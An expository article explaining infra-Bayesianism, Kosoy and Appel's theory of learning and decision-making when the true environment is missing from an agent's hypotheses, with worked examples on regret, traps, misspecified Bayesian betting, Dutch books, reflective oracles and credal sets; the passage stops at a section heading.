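# Infra-Bayesianism: learning and deciding when the truth is not among the hypotheses

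## Agents, environments and regret: the terms needed

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent can form beliefs, learn and make decisions when none of its hypotheses describes the world exactly. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (who posts as Diffractor) published it in August 2020 in a series of online posts that opens with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. It modifies Bayesian theory, in which an agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis and revises those probabilities as evidence arrives. Bayesian guarantees of successful learning mostly assume that one of the hypotheses is true. Kosoy and Appel sought guarantees without that assumption by letting a single hypothesis be a whole set of probability distributions, an idea they took from an older field called imprecise probability. Kosoy had already written scattered posts on "incomplete models" and applied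 the idea to forecasting in a paper that the *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* dates to 2017. Appel planned to gather the posts into one short piece, but the details did not work out, and Kosoy then found a more general mathematics that included the earlier ideas as special cases. According to Appel, almost all the ideas and theorems are Kosoy's, while Appel fleshed out the proofs and wrote the text.

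Infra-Bayesianism is part of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme that she first described in 2018 and restated in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). The programme aims to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, so that researchers could prove, within an explicit model, whether a given AI design pursues the goals its designers intended. It starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every computable environment, gives the simpler ones more weight and maximises expected reward. Kosoy lists several defects of AIXI: it cannot be computed, it can value only what it observes, and it has no guarantee of doing well in the particular world it inhabits. Infra-Bayesianism addresses one source of the last defect, which is that the true environment may be missing from the agent's hypotheses. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents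 Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) places the theory within the broader field of agent foundations, which seeks precise models of agents that are part of the world they act in.

### A bird with two levers

The theory borrows its setting from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting and observing what follows. Brittany Gelb's *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) explains that setting with a bird that steps on levers to get seeds. The post belongs to the sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy and Appel now recommend to newcomers over their own sequence. In the two-lever version used here, the bird takes one of two actions at each step, *left* or *right*, and receives one of two observations, *seed* or *nothing*.

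A *history* is a finite record of the actions and observations so far, such as (left, nothing), (right, seed). A *policy* is a rule that gives the bird's action after every possible history. One policy is "always press left". Another, which we call stay-or-switch, is "press left first, then stay with a lever that has just given a seed and switch from one that has not". A policy may also randomise, but the bird gains nothing by this in a known environment, because a random policy is equivalent to choosing a deterministic policy at random, which on average does no better than the best of those policies.

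An *environment* is a rule giving the probability of each next observation from the history and the action just taken. Suppose there are two candidates:

- In Left-rich, the left lever gives a seed with probability 0.9 and the right lever with probability 0.3.
- In Right-rich, the left lever gives a seed with probability 0.3 and the right lever with probability 0.9.

Neither of these environments depends on the history, but others may. For example, a lever could give a reward only if the bird did not press it the time before. But the definition excludes environments that respond to what the bird *would have done* after some other history.

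A *reward* is a number assigned to what the bird observes, here 1 for a seed and 0 for nothing. (Gelb uses losses, which only reverses the sign.) A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every history, which is the product of the probabilities of its steps. In Left-rich, a stay-or-switch bird sees two seeds in a row with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and it sees nothing from the left lever and then a seed from the right one with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. The expected reward of a policy π in an environment μ, written V(π, μ), is the average total reward over all histories, weighted by their probabilities. For stay-or-switch in Left-rich, over two presses, it is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.03 = 1.74 seeds.

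### Choosing under a prior

The bird does not know which environment it is in. The environments it considers possible make up its *hypothesis class*, and its *prior* is the probability it gives to each before observing anything. Let the prior be 0.6 for Left-rich and 0.4 for Right-rich.

Suppose the bird presses left and gets nothing. That outcome has probability 0.1 under Left-rich and 0.7 under Right-rich. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior weight by the probability of the outcome under that hypothesis, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The new weight of Left-rich is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.28), or about 0.18. The revised weights are called the *posterior*.

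Averaging the two environments' predictions with the current weights produces a third environment, the *Bayesian mixture*. On the first press, it gives the left lever a 0.66 chance of a seed and the right lever 0.54. After one failed press on the left, these chances become about 0.41 and 0.79. The mixture's predictions therefore depend on the history, even though neither component's predictions do, and they already account for everything the bird can learn. The mixture is an ordinary environment that behaves exactly like a world in which either Left-rich or Right-rich is chosen at random at the start and then stays fixed.

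The *expected-utility rule* tells the agent to choose the policy with the highest probability-weighted reward, meaning the highest value of

0.6 × V(π, Left-rich) + 0.4 × V(π, Right-rich)

or, for a general hypothesis class, the prior-weighted sum of V(π, μ) over all its members. The same number is the policy's expected reward in the mixture. A policy that maximises it is *Bayes-optimal*. For two presses the leading candidates compare as follows.

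| Policy | Expected seeds in Left-rich | Expected seeds in Right-rich | Average under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1.80 | 0.60 | 1.32 |
| Always right | 0.60 | 1.80 | 1.08 |
| Left first, then stay or switch | 1.74 | 1.02 | 1.45 |
| Right first, then stay or switch | 1.02 | 1.74 | 1.31 |

Stay-or-switch, starting on the left, is Bayes-optimal. It gets 0.06 of a seed less than "always left" in Left-rich, because one failure there is usually bad luck and the bird should have stayed. But it does much better than "always left" in Right-rich.

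The usual defence of maximising expected utility is that several theorems, the best known being von Neumann and Morgenstern's, derive the rule from a few natural conditions on an agent's preferences. Kosoy treats these theorems as evidence for the rule, not proof of it. She gives more weight to how much theory researchers have built on it, in fields such as economics and control theory, and she does not count AIXI's reliance on it among AIXI's defects.

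### Regret and learnability

*Regret* measures what the bird's ignorance costs. The regret of a policy against an environment is the expected reward of the best policy for that environment minus the expected reward of the policy in question:

Reg(π, μ) = (highest V any policy attains in μ) − V(π, μ)

A bird that knew its environment would press the better lever twice and expect 1.80 seeds. Stay-or-switch therefore has regret 0.06 against Left-rich and 0.78 against Right-rich. Its *Bayesian regret* is the average of these, weighted by the prior: 0.6 × 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.78, or about 0.35. The policy with the lowest Bayesian regret is always the one with the highest expected reward under the prior, because the informed bird's average reward is the same whichever policy the uninformed bird follows.

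Even if the two criteria agree, Kosoy looks at regret because a Bayes-optimal policy does well on average over a large collection of possible worlds, and an agent only ever meets one of them. She wants a guarantee that holds in each environment separately. She also equates learning with such a guarantee, so that an agent has learned a fact when it behaves as well as the fact allows.

Learning takes time, so the guarantee has to concern the long run. With infinitely many steps a plain sum of rewards may be infinite, and the standard remedy is to discount. Let r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on be the rewards at successive steps and let γ be a number from 0 up to but not including 1. The total reward is then

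(1 − γ) × (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

The factor in front keeps the total between 0 and 1. An agent with discount γ looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, so its horizon grows as γ approaches 1. A hypothesis class is *learnable* if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose regret goes to zero in every environment of the class as γ goes to 1. No policy in the family has to be exactly optimal in any environment.

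The two-lever class is learnable. With γ = 0.9999, the horizon is about 10,000 presses, and the bird can press left a hundred times before it decides. About ninety seeds point to Left-rich and about thirty to Right-rich, so it will almost never decide wrongly. The hundred trial presses carry about one per cent of the total weight, and even if all of them were on the wrong lever, the bird would lose only 0.6 of that. With longer horizons the bird can use more trial presses, say the square root of the horizon, and both the chance of a wrong decision and the loss from the trials shrink towards zero.

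That policy does not use a prior. Gelb gives the result that if a countable class is learnable and the prior gives every member positive weight, then the Bayes-optimal policies learn it too. Because the class is learnable, some family of policies drives the regret to zero in every environment, and since no regret exceeds 1, the family's Bayesian regret also goes to zero. The Bayes-optimal policies have Bayesian regret at least as low, so theirs goes to zero too. Bayesian regret is a weighted sum of non-negative terms, so the regret in any one environment is at most the Bayesian regret divided by that environment's prior weight. For Right-rich, with weight 0.4, the regret is at most 2.5 times the Bayesian regret, which still goes to zero. This bound does not apply to an environment with weight zero, where a Bayes-optimal policy may do arbitrarily badly.

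A class can be learnable in this sense and still take very long to learn. Kosoy's example is a password. Suppose the bird gets seeds only after entering a secret sequence of twenty lefts and rights, and a wrong sequence sends it back to the start. The class is learnable, since it is finite and the bird can always start again. But there are about a million possible sequences, so the bird should expect to try half a million of them, which takes about ten million presses to learn only twenty bits of information. Kosoy concludes that one cannot in general expect regret to grow slowly with the amount of information the agent has to learn.

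### Traps

Some classes of environments are not learnable at any speed. Suppose the bird's first press determines all its rewards. In one environment, pressing left first brings a seed at every step for ever, and pressing right first brings none. In the other, the levers are swapped. This is a version of Hutter's HeavenHell example, which Gelb retells. The bird learns which environment it is in from its first observation, but by then it can no longer change its rewards. If it presses left first with probability *p*, its regret is 1 − *p* in the first environment and *p* in the second. These sum to 1, so one of them is at least a half, however long the horizon is.

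A *trap* is a state, like this one, that the informed agent would have avoided and from which the agent cannot recover. Each of the two environments is trivially learnable by itself, but the pair is unlearnable because the action that is right in one is ruinous in the other. A Bayesian bird with weights 0.6 and 0.4 presses left and has a Bayesian regret of 0.4 at every horizon. It is still Bayes-optimal, since no other policy does better on average.

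Irreversibility alone does not make a trap, because regret measures only how much worse the agent does than an informed agent. If every policy eventually leads to the same bad state, the informed agent ends up there too. Regret also depends on which uncertainty counts as ignorance. Suppose the bird has a single hypothesis, in which a random draw within the environment decides which lever is good, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The bird faces the same probabilities as before and acts the same way, but its regret is now zero, because even an agent that knew this environment perfectly would know only these probabilities.

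AIXI's hypothesis class, all computable environments, contains pairs like the one above, so no regret bound can hold for it. Most positive results in reinforcement learning avoid this problem by assuming that the environment is a *Markov decision process*, in which the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and the action taken, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. Every environment satisfies the first assumption if the whole history counts as the state, but Kosoy considers the second plainly false of the real world, where jumping off a cliff is often irreversible. Without the second assumption, even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy becomes NP-hard, which in practice means intractable, with only a handful of deterministic hypotheses.

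She treats traps as a separate problem from the one infra-Bayesianism addresses, with its own research proposals. In one proposal, the agent starts with actions it already knows to be safe and uses them to explore and discover others. Even with that problem solved, a regret guarantee covers only the environments in the hypothesis class. Applying it to the agent's actual environment requires *realizability*, the assumption that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses (a "grain of truth", when the prior must also give it positive weight).

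## Why learning guarantees assume that the truth is among the hypotheses

Learning theorists assume realizability because their main guarantees depend on one inequality, which is vacuous without it. The simplest case is a forecaster that observes a sequence of symbols without acting on it. Before each symbol, the forecaster assigns a probability to every possible value. Let μ be the true environment, *w* the prior weight the forecaster gives it, and ξ the Bayesian mixture of all the forecaster's hypotheses.

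### The ln(1/w) bound

Because the mixture weights each hypothesis by its prior, the probability ξ(*x*) that it gives a history *x* is a sum of terms that are never negative. One of them is *w* × μ(*x*), so

ξ(x) ≥ w × μ(x)

Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, calls this property dominance and considers it the mixture's most important property. Turning dominance into a guarantee requires a measure of forecasting error, and *log loss* is a convenient one. A forecaster who gave probability *p* to the symbol that then appeared loses ln(1/*p*), measured in *nats*. The loss is 0 if *p* was 1, about 0.7 if *p* was 1/2, and about 4.6 if *p* was 1/100.

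Since logarithms turn products into sums, the forecaster's total log loss over a history *x* is ln(1/ξ(*x*)). Someone who knew μ all along would have lost ln(1/μ(*x*)). The difference is what ignorance cost, and by dominance

ln(1/ξ(x)) − ln(1/μ(x)) = ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ ln(1/w)

This bound does not depend on the length of the history, so a forecaster that gave the truth a prior weight of 1/1000 loses at most 6.9 nats more in total than one that knew the truth from the start.

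At each step, the mixture's expected excess loss is zero if its probabilities are the true ones, and positive otherwise. The sum of these expected losses stays below 6.9 nats however long the sequence runs, so they must shrink towards zero and the mixture's probabilities must approach the true ones. When the true environment is deterministic, the bound also limits how often the mixture can give the actual next symbol a probability below one half. Each time it does so, it loses more than 0.69 nats, so with *w* = 1/1000 this can happen at most nine times.

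The bound ln(1/*w*) grows slowly as the prior weight *w* on the truth shrinks. At a weight of one in a million, it is only 13.8 nats. But at weight zero it is infinite, so the guarantee no longer limits the forecaster's loss.

The prior can, however, give the exact truth zero weight if it gives enough weight to hypotheses very near it. If the hypotheses are all the possible biases of a coin, for example, every exact bias has weight zero, but the biases close to the true one together have some weight. Hutter shows that the excess loss then grows roughly as half the logarithm of the number of observations, which is still negligible per observation.

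### From prediction to action

Good predictions lead to good decisions when the agent's choices do not affect the sequence, as when a gambler bets on the weather. Hutter assumes that the agent loses between 0 and 1 in each round and chooses whatever minimises its expected loss under the mixture. The square root of its total expected loss then exceeds that of an informed agent by at most √(2 ln(1/*w*)), or about 3.7 for a weight of 1/1000. If the informed agent's expected loss is 10,000, the uninformed agent's is at most about 10,757, and the ratio of the two tends to 1 as the period grows.

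The bird with two levers has a harder problem, because what it observes depends on what it does. If it only presses the left lever, it learns to predict that lever very well but learns nothing about the right one. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, notes the same limit on the best-known convergence theorem, Blackwell and Dubins's theorem on the merging of opinions. An agent with a grain of truth eventually predicts accurately what happens under the policy it follows, but may stay wrong forever about what would have happened under another.

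*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example in which two agents never discover the truth, even though their priors give it positive weight. The agents repeatedly play matching pennies, a game in which agent 1 wins a round if both players show the same side of a coin and agent 2 wins if they show different sides. Agent 1 repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, and agent 2 always shows heads. Agent 1 wins two-thirds of the rounds and agent 2 wins one-third, though either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern. Neither does, because each has a *dogmatic* prior, under which any departure from its present policy very probably leads to zero reward forever. Each agent therefore considers the experiment that would reveal the truth far too dangerous to try.

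Acting well therefore requires something in addition to realizability. A learnable hypothesis class is sufficient, because learnability rules out the traps that dogmatic priors depend on. Another option is forced exploration, as in *Thompson sampling*, where the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its posterior, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues rely on a theorem that such an agent eventually acts about as well as an informed agent would from the same point on. This guarantee is weaker than vanishing regret, since an agent that has already fallen into a trap satisfies it trivially.

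### A coin that neither hypothesis describes

Without realizability, a Bayesian agent can fail even in an environment that has no traps and requires no exploration. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.4, and before each toss the agent stakes 1 on heads or tails at even odds. It sees the result of every toss, whichever way it bets. It starts with equal weight on two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.1 and that it is 0.6.

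Which hypothesis wins depends on each one's *divergence* from the truth, which is the average extra log loss per toss from forecasting with that hypothesis instead of the true probabilities. The divergence is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9), or 0.311 nats, for the first hypothesis and 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.6) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.081 nats, for the second.

| Hypothesis | Divergence from the truth | Best bet if it were true | What that bet really earns per round |
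|---|---|---|---|
| Heads 0.1 | 0.311 nats | Tails | +0.2 |
| Heads 0.6 | 0.081 nats | Heads | −0.2 |

The posterior concentrates on the hypothesis with the smaller divergence. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by six, and each tail multiplies them by only 4/9, so forty heads outweigh sixty tails. After a hundred tosses in those proportions, the odds are about ten billion to one. The agent bets heads from then on and loses an average of 0.2 a round. Under the hypothesis it has rejected, it would have bet tails and gained an average of 0.2, so its regret grows by an average of 0.4 a round for ever.

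In this example, learning makes the agent's bets worse. At the start its mixture gives heads a probability of 0.35, so it correctly bets tails. After ten tosses with four heads, the probability rises to about 0.55, and the agent switches to the losing bet. It goes on expecting to gain 0.2 a round while it loses 0.2 on average. A human gambler would become suspicious, but the agent can't conclude that both hypotheses are wrong, because Bayes' rule can only move weight between them.

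The posterior ranks hypotheses by log loss, which heavily penalises the hypothesis 0.1 for treating heads as rare. But the best bet at even odds depends only on whether the true probability of heads is above or below one half. These two criteria are guaranteed to agree eventually only if the true hypothesis is in the class, because it is then best by both.

Gelb gives two more cases in which a forecaster assumes a coin has an unknown but fixed bias and considers all biases equally likely. The forecaster therefore predicts heads with probability (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. In the first case, the coin alternates between tails and heads. The forecast tends to one half, which Gelb counts as a reasonable approximation and the best available in the class. In the second, the outcomes come in runs of doubling length: one head, two tails, four heads,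 eight tails and so on. At the end of each run, the forecaster gives a probability of about two-thirds to the outcome that has just ended its run, and it takes roughly a third of the next run to favor the right outcome. Its mistakes therefore last longer with each run, and the forecast never settles.

Even the harmless case can do harm when the forecasts are used for betting. Suppose the forecaster bets on whichever side it thinks is more likely and abstains when it thinks the two are equally likely. Against the alternating coin, whenever it bets, it picks the side that has just come up, so it loses every bet.

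### Why the world is not on the agent's list

Adding the hypothesis "heads 0.4" would solve the agent's problem with the 0.4 coin, and a fine grid of biases would solve it for practically any coin. The case for infra-Bayesianism depends on the claim that an agent in the physical world cannot solve the problem by enlarging its hypothesis class in this way.

One argument that the truth is not among an agent's hypotheses is that the world is too complex. An agent has to derive predictions from its hypotheses and compare them with what it sees, so it can use only hypotheses that take less computation than the agent itself. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, observe that an exact description of the real world as a Markov decision process would need an astronomically large number of states, and that any family of models rich enough to include exact physical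 law would be intractably large. Even AIXI, an idealised agent, has this problem. Its hypotheses are all computable, while AIXI is not, so they do not include a world that contains AIXI. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Kosoy described the consequence as a dogma. A Bayesian agent assigns probability one to the world having low computational complexity, because this is true under every hypothesis it has. Since the belief is false, she finds it unsurprising that the agent runs into trouble.

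The other argument is that the world contains the agent, and it is difficult to work out what the agent will do. As Kosoy puts it, nobody can tell you what you are going to do, because you might listen to the prediction and do the opposite. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) gives the same paradox for programs. If some procedure could determine any program's output, one could write a program that looks up its own output and returns a different answer. People often describe the difficulty as one of size, saying that an agent cannot fit inside its own head, but a program can contain a complete description of its own source code by a standard trick called quining, which Leike and colleagues use in their own construction.

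Gelb calls this limitation *irreflexivity* and extends it to agents that model one another. If Omega, a powerful predictor, has a perfect model of Bob, then Bob cannot have a perfect model of Omega, because that model would include a perfect model of Bob himself. The same limitation applies to an agent that wants to predict the result of rewriting its own code.

A reader of Gelb's post questioned how much this matters for learning, since a learner can sometimes identify a hypothesis that it can't feasibly simulate. For example, a learner may need to find out which of two functions on networks it faces. One gives the size of the largest group of nodes that are all linked to each other, and the other gives the size of the largest group with no links at all. Both are infeasible to compute in general, but the learner can tell them apart with a single query, by asking for the value on a network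 of *n* nodes where every pair is linked. The answer is *n* for the first function and 1 for the second.

A commenter replying in the same thread accepts the point but considers it mostly immaterial, because outside contrived examples, classes that are feasible to learn rarely contain hypotheses that are infeasible to evaluate. The commenter finds it extremely implausible that anyone could specify a class that is feasible to learn and also includes an exact description of the universe. That seems right, but it means the argument from complexity is a strong plausibility argument, not a theorem. The argument also shows only that the exact truth is missing from the hypotheses. It doesn't show how much an agent loses by being slightly wrong, which depends on what the agent faces.

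### Dutch-booking Bayesians

In Gelb's main thought experiment, a Bayesian agent named Bob faces an opponent named Omega. In each round, Omega chooses one of two yes-no questions to ask Bob. The answer to each question is yes with probability one half. Bob may bet on yes, bet on no, or refuse to bet. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Omega is good at predicting both the true answers and how Bob would respond to each question.

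Bob has a single joint distribution over the two answers and Omega's choice, and he assumes that his bet doesn't influence the true answer. Whatever that distribution is, once he hears the question, he gives at least one of the two answers a probability of at least one half. He expects to gain at least 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05 by betting on that answer, so he always bets.

Say that Bob would answer yes to both questions. If the answers are independent, each row of this table has probability one quarter.

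| Answer to question 1 | Answer to question 2 | Omega asks | Bob's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Either | +$1.10 |
| Yes | No | Question 2 | −$1.00 |
| No | Yes | Question 1 | −$1.00 |
| No | No | Either | −$1.00 |

Bob expects to gain at least five cents a round but loses 47.5 cents on average. Any other fixed pair of answers does equally badly, since Bob is right on both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega can ask one that he gets wrong. A series of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss is called a *Dutch book*. Bob can still win a given round, so his loss becomes practically certain only over many rounds.

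Gelb's infra-Bayesian agent, Ingrid, uses a set of distributions, while Bob uses only one. The set contains every distribution of the kind Bob considered, covering all the ways Omega's choice might depend on the true answers. Ingrid judges a plan by its lowest expected value over the set. For each pair of answers she might give, the set contains a distribution like the table above, under which betting loses 47.5 cents. Refusing is worth zero under every distribution in the set, so she refuses.

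How strongly this counts against Bayesian theory depends on what we assume about Bob. If he had a private coin that Omega could not predict, he could answer at random, be right half the time and actually earn his five cents. Kosoy and Appel's introductory post does not assume such a coin, because an agent's source of randomness may be biased, insecure or missing. The result also depends on Bob's causal assumption. If he considered the hypothesis that whatever he answers will be wrong three times out of four, a few losses would convince him of it, and he would stop betting. Gelb concludes that Bob must either accept a strange causal story, in which his answers affect facts that were settled beforehand, or keep losing. Ingrid avoids both, though if Omega were picking questions by tossing a coin, her caution would cost her five cents a round.

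### Guarantees that tolerate a false model

Researchers had tried to do without realizability before infra-Bayesianism. In their introductory post, Kosoy and Appel acknowledge classical results for learners that predict without influencing what they see. In this *agnostic* setting, the learner aims to do nearly as well as the best hypothesis in the class, even if that hypothesis is false. For Bayesian forecasting, the best result they found was by Shalizi, who assumes that the true environment is *ergodic*, which roughly means that its long-run behaviour settles into a stable statistical pattern. Kosoy objected on AXRP that the real world settles in this way only at thermodynamic equilibrium, when nothing interesting happens any more. Assuming stability also doesn't help with the 0.4 coin, whose long-run behaviour is already stable. Kosoy and Appel found few comparable results for reinforcement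 learning.

Appel and Kosoy (2025) discuss two existing approaches to decision-making with false models. The first adds a term to the regret bound, proportional to the number of rounds and to some measure of the distance between the true environment and the agent's nearest model. This bound is useful when the distance is small. If the coin's true probability of heads were 0.49 and the agent believed it was 0.51, the agent would bet on the wrong side, but its regret would be only 0.04 a round. If the true probability is 0.4 and the nearest model is 0.6, the bound allows regret of 0.4 a round.

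Appel and Kosoy claim that the approach has two limits. Most of the work covers only model-free methods, in which the agent estimates the value of its actions without modelling how the world works. The model must also typically be close to the truth *everywhere*, but realistic approximations tend to be good in some regions and poor in others. One of their examples is a household robot, which can predict furniture well and people badly. If the model's distance from the truth depends on its worst region, an excellent model of the furniture does not improve the bound.

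The second approach does not model the source of the rewards. A *bandit* problem is a repeated choice between several options, like the arms of a slot machine, and in an *adversarial* bandit the rewards may follow any sequence, even one chosen by an opponent. The agent tracks how well each option has done and gradually shifts towards the better ones, while keeping some randomness in its choices. Its regret, measured against the best single option in hindsight, grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. This solves the problem of the 0.4 coin. Over 10,000 rounds, an agent that treats "heads" and "tails" as two arms has a regret on the order of 100, compared with about 4,000 for the Bayesian with the two false hypotheses.

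This is hard to extend to actions with lasting effects. In adversarial reinforcement learning, the environment may change its behaviour between episodes, and an "option" is now a complete policy for an episode. Appel and Kosoy report many intractability results in this field. They cite a theorem that gives a family of environments in which the lower bound on regret against the best policy in hindsight grows exponentially with the length of the episode. They avoid this bound by comparing the agent with a less demanding standard, based on worst-case value. They add that even the tractable cases need a simple, unambiguous description of each round. In a linear adversarial bandit, for instance, the reward function may change between rounds, but it must always be linear in the option chosen. Their own framework allows part of each round to go undescribed. Appel and Kosoy advocate a competing approach,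 but that does not affect the exponential lower bound, which is a theorem.

### Reflective oracles

A third remedy, from game theory, keeps realizability and tries to make it true, at least where the obstacle is self-reference. Kalai and Lehrer showed in 1993 that if Bayesian players of an infinitely repeated game each give positive prior probability to the strategies the others use, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a negligible amount by switching strategy. But the other players are Bayesians too, so each player's prior must include strategies that are best responses to beliefs about strategies. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that contains the Bayes-optimal responses to beliefs over that same class.

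Leike and colleagues describe a small class with this property for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Every strategy in the class cooperates until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. A Bayesian who expects such opponents will adopt a strategy of the same form. But adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, puts the best response outside the class. Leike and colleagues consider this typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers.

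Their solution is a *reflective oracle*, an idealised device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with a probability greater than *p*?", even for programs that query the oracle themselves. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below *p*, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly *p*. Allowing random answers avoids the liar paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, and then does the opposite of what the oracle answers. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

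Leike and colleagues use a hypothesis class of all environments that a program with access to such an oracle can compute. The class contains its own Bayesian mixture, and an optimal policy for each environment in the class can be computed with the oracle. An agent's hypotheses can therefore include a world it shares with other agents as powerful as itself. In a longer treatment, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, concede that the 2016 version did not formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem entirely correctly. The earlier work concentrated on unknown games and Thompson sampling, and the 2025 paper supplies the missing proof for Bayesian players in known repeated games.

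Reflective oracles answer the claim that agents cannot consistently have each other among their hypotheses, but they do much less about complexity. A reflective oracle is *limit-computable*, which means that some program produces a series of guesses that converge on its answers, but nobody can tell how close the current guess is. An agent with a fixed amount of computing power cannot consult one, and its hypotheses must still take less computation than the agent itself. Dogmatic priors also remain possible, as with the matching-pennies players above, who never learn to play well even though they have reflective oracles and a grain of truth.

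### When a false model does no harm

Every working statistician uses false models, usually with good results, so a Bayesian may reasonably ask why misspecification calls for a new theory. Even the coin example partly supports this doubt. With the hypotheses 0.1 and 0.6, the posterior settles on 0.6 whenever the true probability of heads is above about 0.31. The agent therefore ends up with the wrong bet only if the true probability is between about 0.31 and 0.5. In the rest of the range, which is more than four-fifths of it, the agent ends up with the right bet even though both hypotheses are crude and almost certainly false. Hutter goes further and argues that the universal mixture, which gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, performs well even in environments that are not computable, and better there than the standard mixtures over continuous families.

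The agent cannot tell from its own beliefs which case it is in. When the truth is 0.4, it is as confident of gaining 0.2 a round as it would be if the truth were 0.6. Its designers can check its winnings, and for a coin that would be enough, because the coin will behave tomorrow as it does today. A track record gives less assurance about an agent that will act in new circumstances, or against opponents who adapt to it, or where one mistake could be very damaging. A guarantee would bound the loss in advance for every environment that meets its premise, including those in which nobody has tested the agent.

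To be useful to a real agent, a learning guarantee needs a premise that the agent's situation can satisfy. The ln(1/*w*) bound is correct, but it doesn't apply to an agent whose prior omits the truth. Kosoy and Appel want to replace its premise with a weaker one, that the world has *some* simple property the agent can describe, however complicated the rest of the world is.

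## What replaces a single probability distribution

A property that an agent can describe, such as "this lever gives a seed with a probability of at most a quarter", usually holds for many probability distributions. An infra-Bayesian agent uses the set of all distributions that have the property as a hypothesis, without assigning probabilities to the set's members. The hypothesis is true if the set contains the true distribution.

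### Credal sets

Suppose an urn holds a very large number of red and black balls, and the agent knows only that at most a quarter of them are red. The probability *p* of drawing red could be anything from 0 to 1/4, and the agent has no grounds for preferring one value to another. This is called *Knightian uncertainty*, after the economist Frank Knight. Daniel Ellsberg later used urns of this kind to test how people choose. Because there are only two outcomes, *p* determines the whole distribution, so a set of distributions is a set of numbers from 0 to 1. In this example, the set is the interval [0, 1/4].

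This interval is a *credal set*, which is a closed, convex set of distributions. A *closed* set contains its limit points. Without its endpoints, the interval would not be closed, because it would include points arbitrarily close to 1/4 but not 1/4 itself. A *convex* set contains every weighted average of its members. The union of [0, 1/4] and [3/4, 1] is closed but not convex, since the average of 1/4 and 3/4 is 1/2, which lies in neither interval. With two outcomes, the credal sets are exactly the closed intervals, including single points. With three outcomes, the distributions fill a triangle, and a credal set can be any closed convex shape inside it.

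Let *f* be the reward as a function of the outcome. Its *worst-case expected value* over a credal set K is the lowest expected value that any member gives:

E_K[f] = min over μ in K of E_μ[f]

*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) uses the example of a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7. A bet that pays 1 on heads has a worst-case value of 0.28, and the same bet on tails, 0.3. These add up to 0.58, and the gap between that and 1 is the width of the interval, 0.42. If K contains a single distribution, there is no gap and E_K is the ordinary expected value. If K contains every distribution, the worst-case value of any bet is its lowest possible payoff. Infra-Bayesian agents choose the policy with the highest worst-case value, which is the maximin rule.

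Restricting hypotheses to closed convex sets costs nothing under this rule. Let μ and ν be two members of a set. The expected value of *f* under their mixture is

E_{pμ+(1−p)ν}[f] = p × E_μ[f] + (1 − p) × E_ν[f]

Adding distributions to a set cannot raise its worst-case expected value. Adding mixtures cannot lower it either, because a mixture's expected value is an average of the expected values of the distributions mixed, and an average is never below the smallest of them. Nor can adding limit points, because the expected value at a limit point is the limit of the expected values near it. A set and its *closed convex hull*, the smallest credal set that contains it, therefore give every *f* the same worst-case value, and *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) treats the two as equivalent for all practical purposes.

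Taking the hull can discard information, depending on what the distributions describe. Suppose the agent knows that a coin is strongly biased, with a probability of heads p that is either at most 1/4 or at least 3/4. The hull of that set is the whole interval [0, 1], which no longer shows the bias. This doesn't matter for a bet on one toss, since the worst-case probability of winning is already 0 for both heads and tails. It does matter for a bet that two tosses will match. The chance of a match is p² + (1 − p)², which is at least 0.625 for every coin the agent considers possible. To keep this information, the agent takes the hull of the distributions over pairs of tosses. Every mixture of them also gives a match a probability of at least 0.625, so the hull excludes two independent tosses of a fair coin, which match only half the time. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses concern entire histories, so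 they keep facts of this kind.

In episode 14 of AXRP, Daniel Filan asked Kosoy what an agent would lose by averaging over the set instead. She replied that it is unclear what the average would be in an infinite-dimensional space, but the main problem is that any average is again a single distribution, which brings back the need for realizability. In the urn example, a uniform average over [0, 1/4] gives red a probability of 1/8, and an agent that pays 1/8 for a bet on red loses money if the urn contains no red balls. An agent that uses the worst-case value gets, on average, at least the value it expects, whichever distribution in the set is true.

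### Combining hypotheses with and without weights

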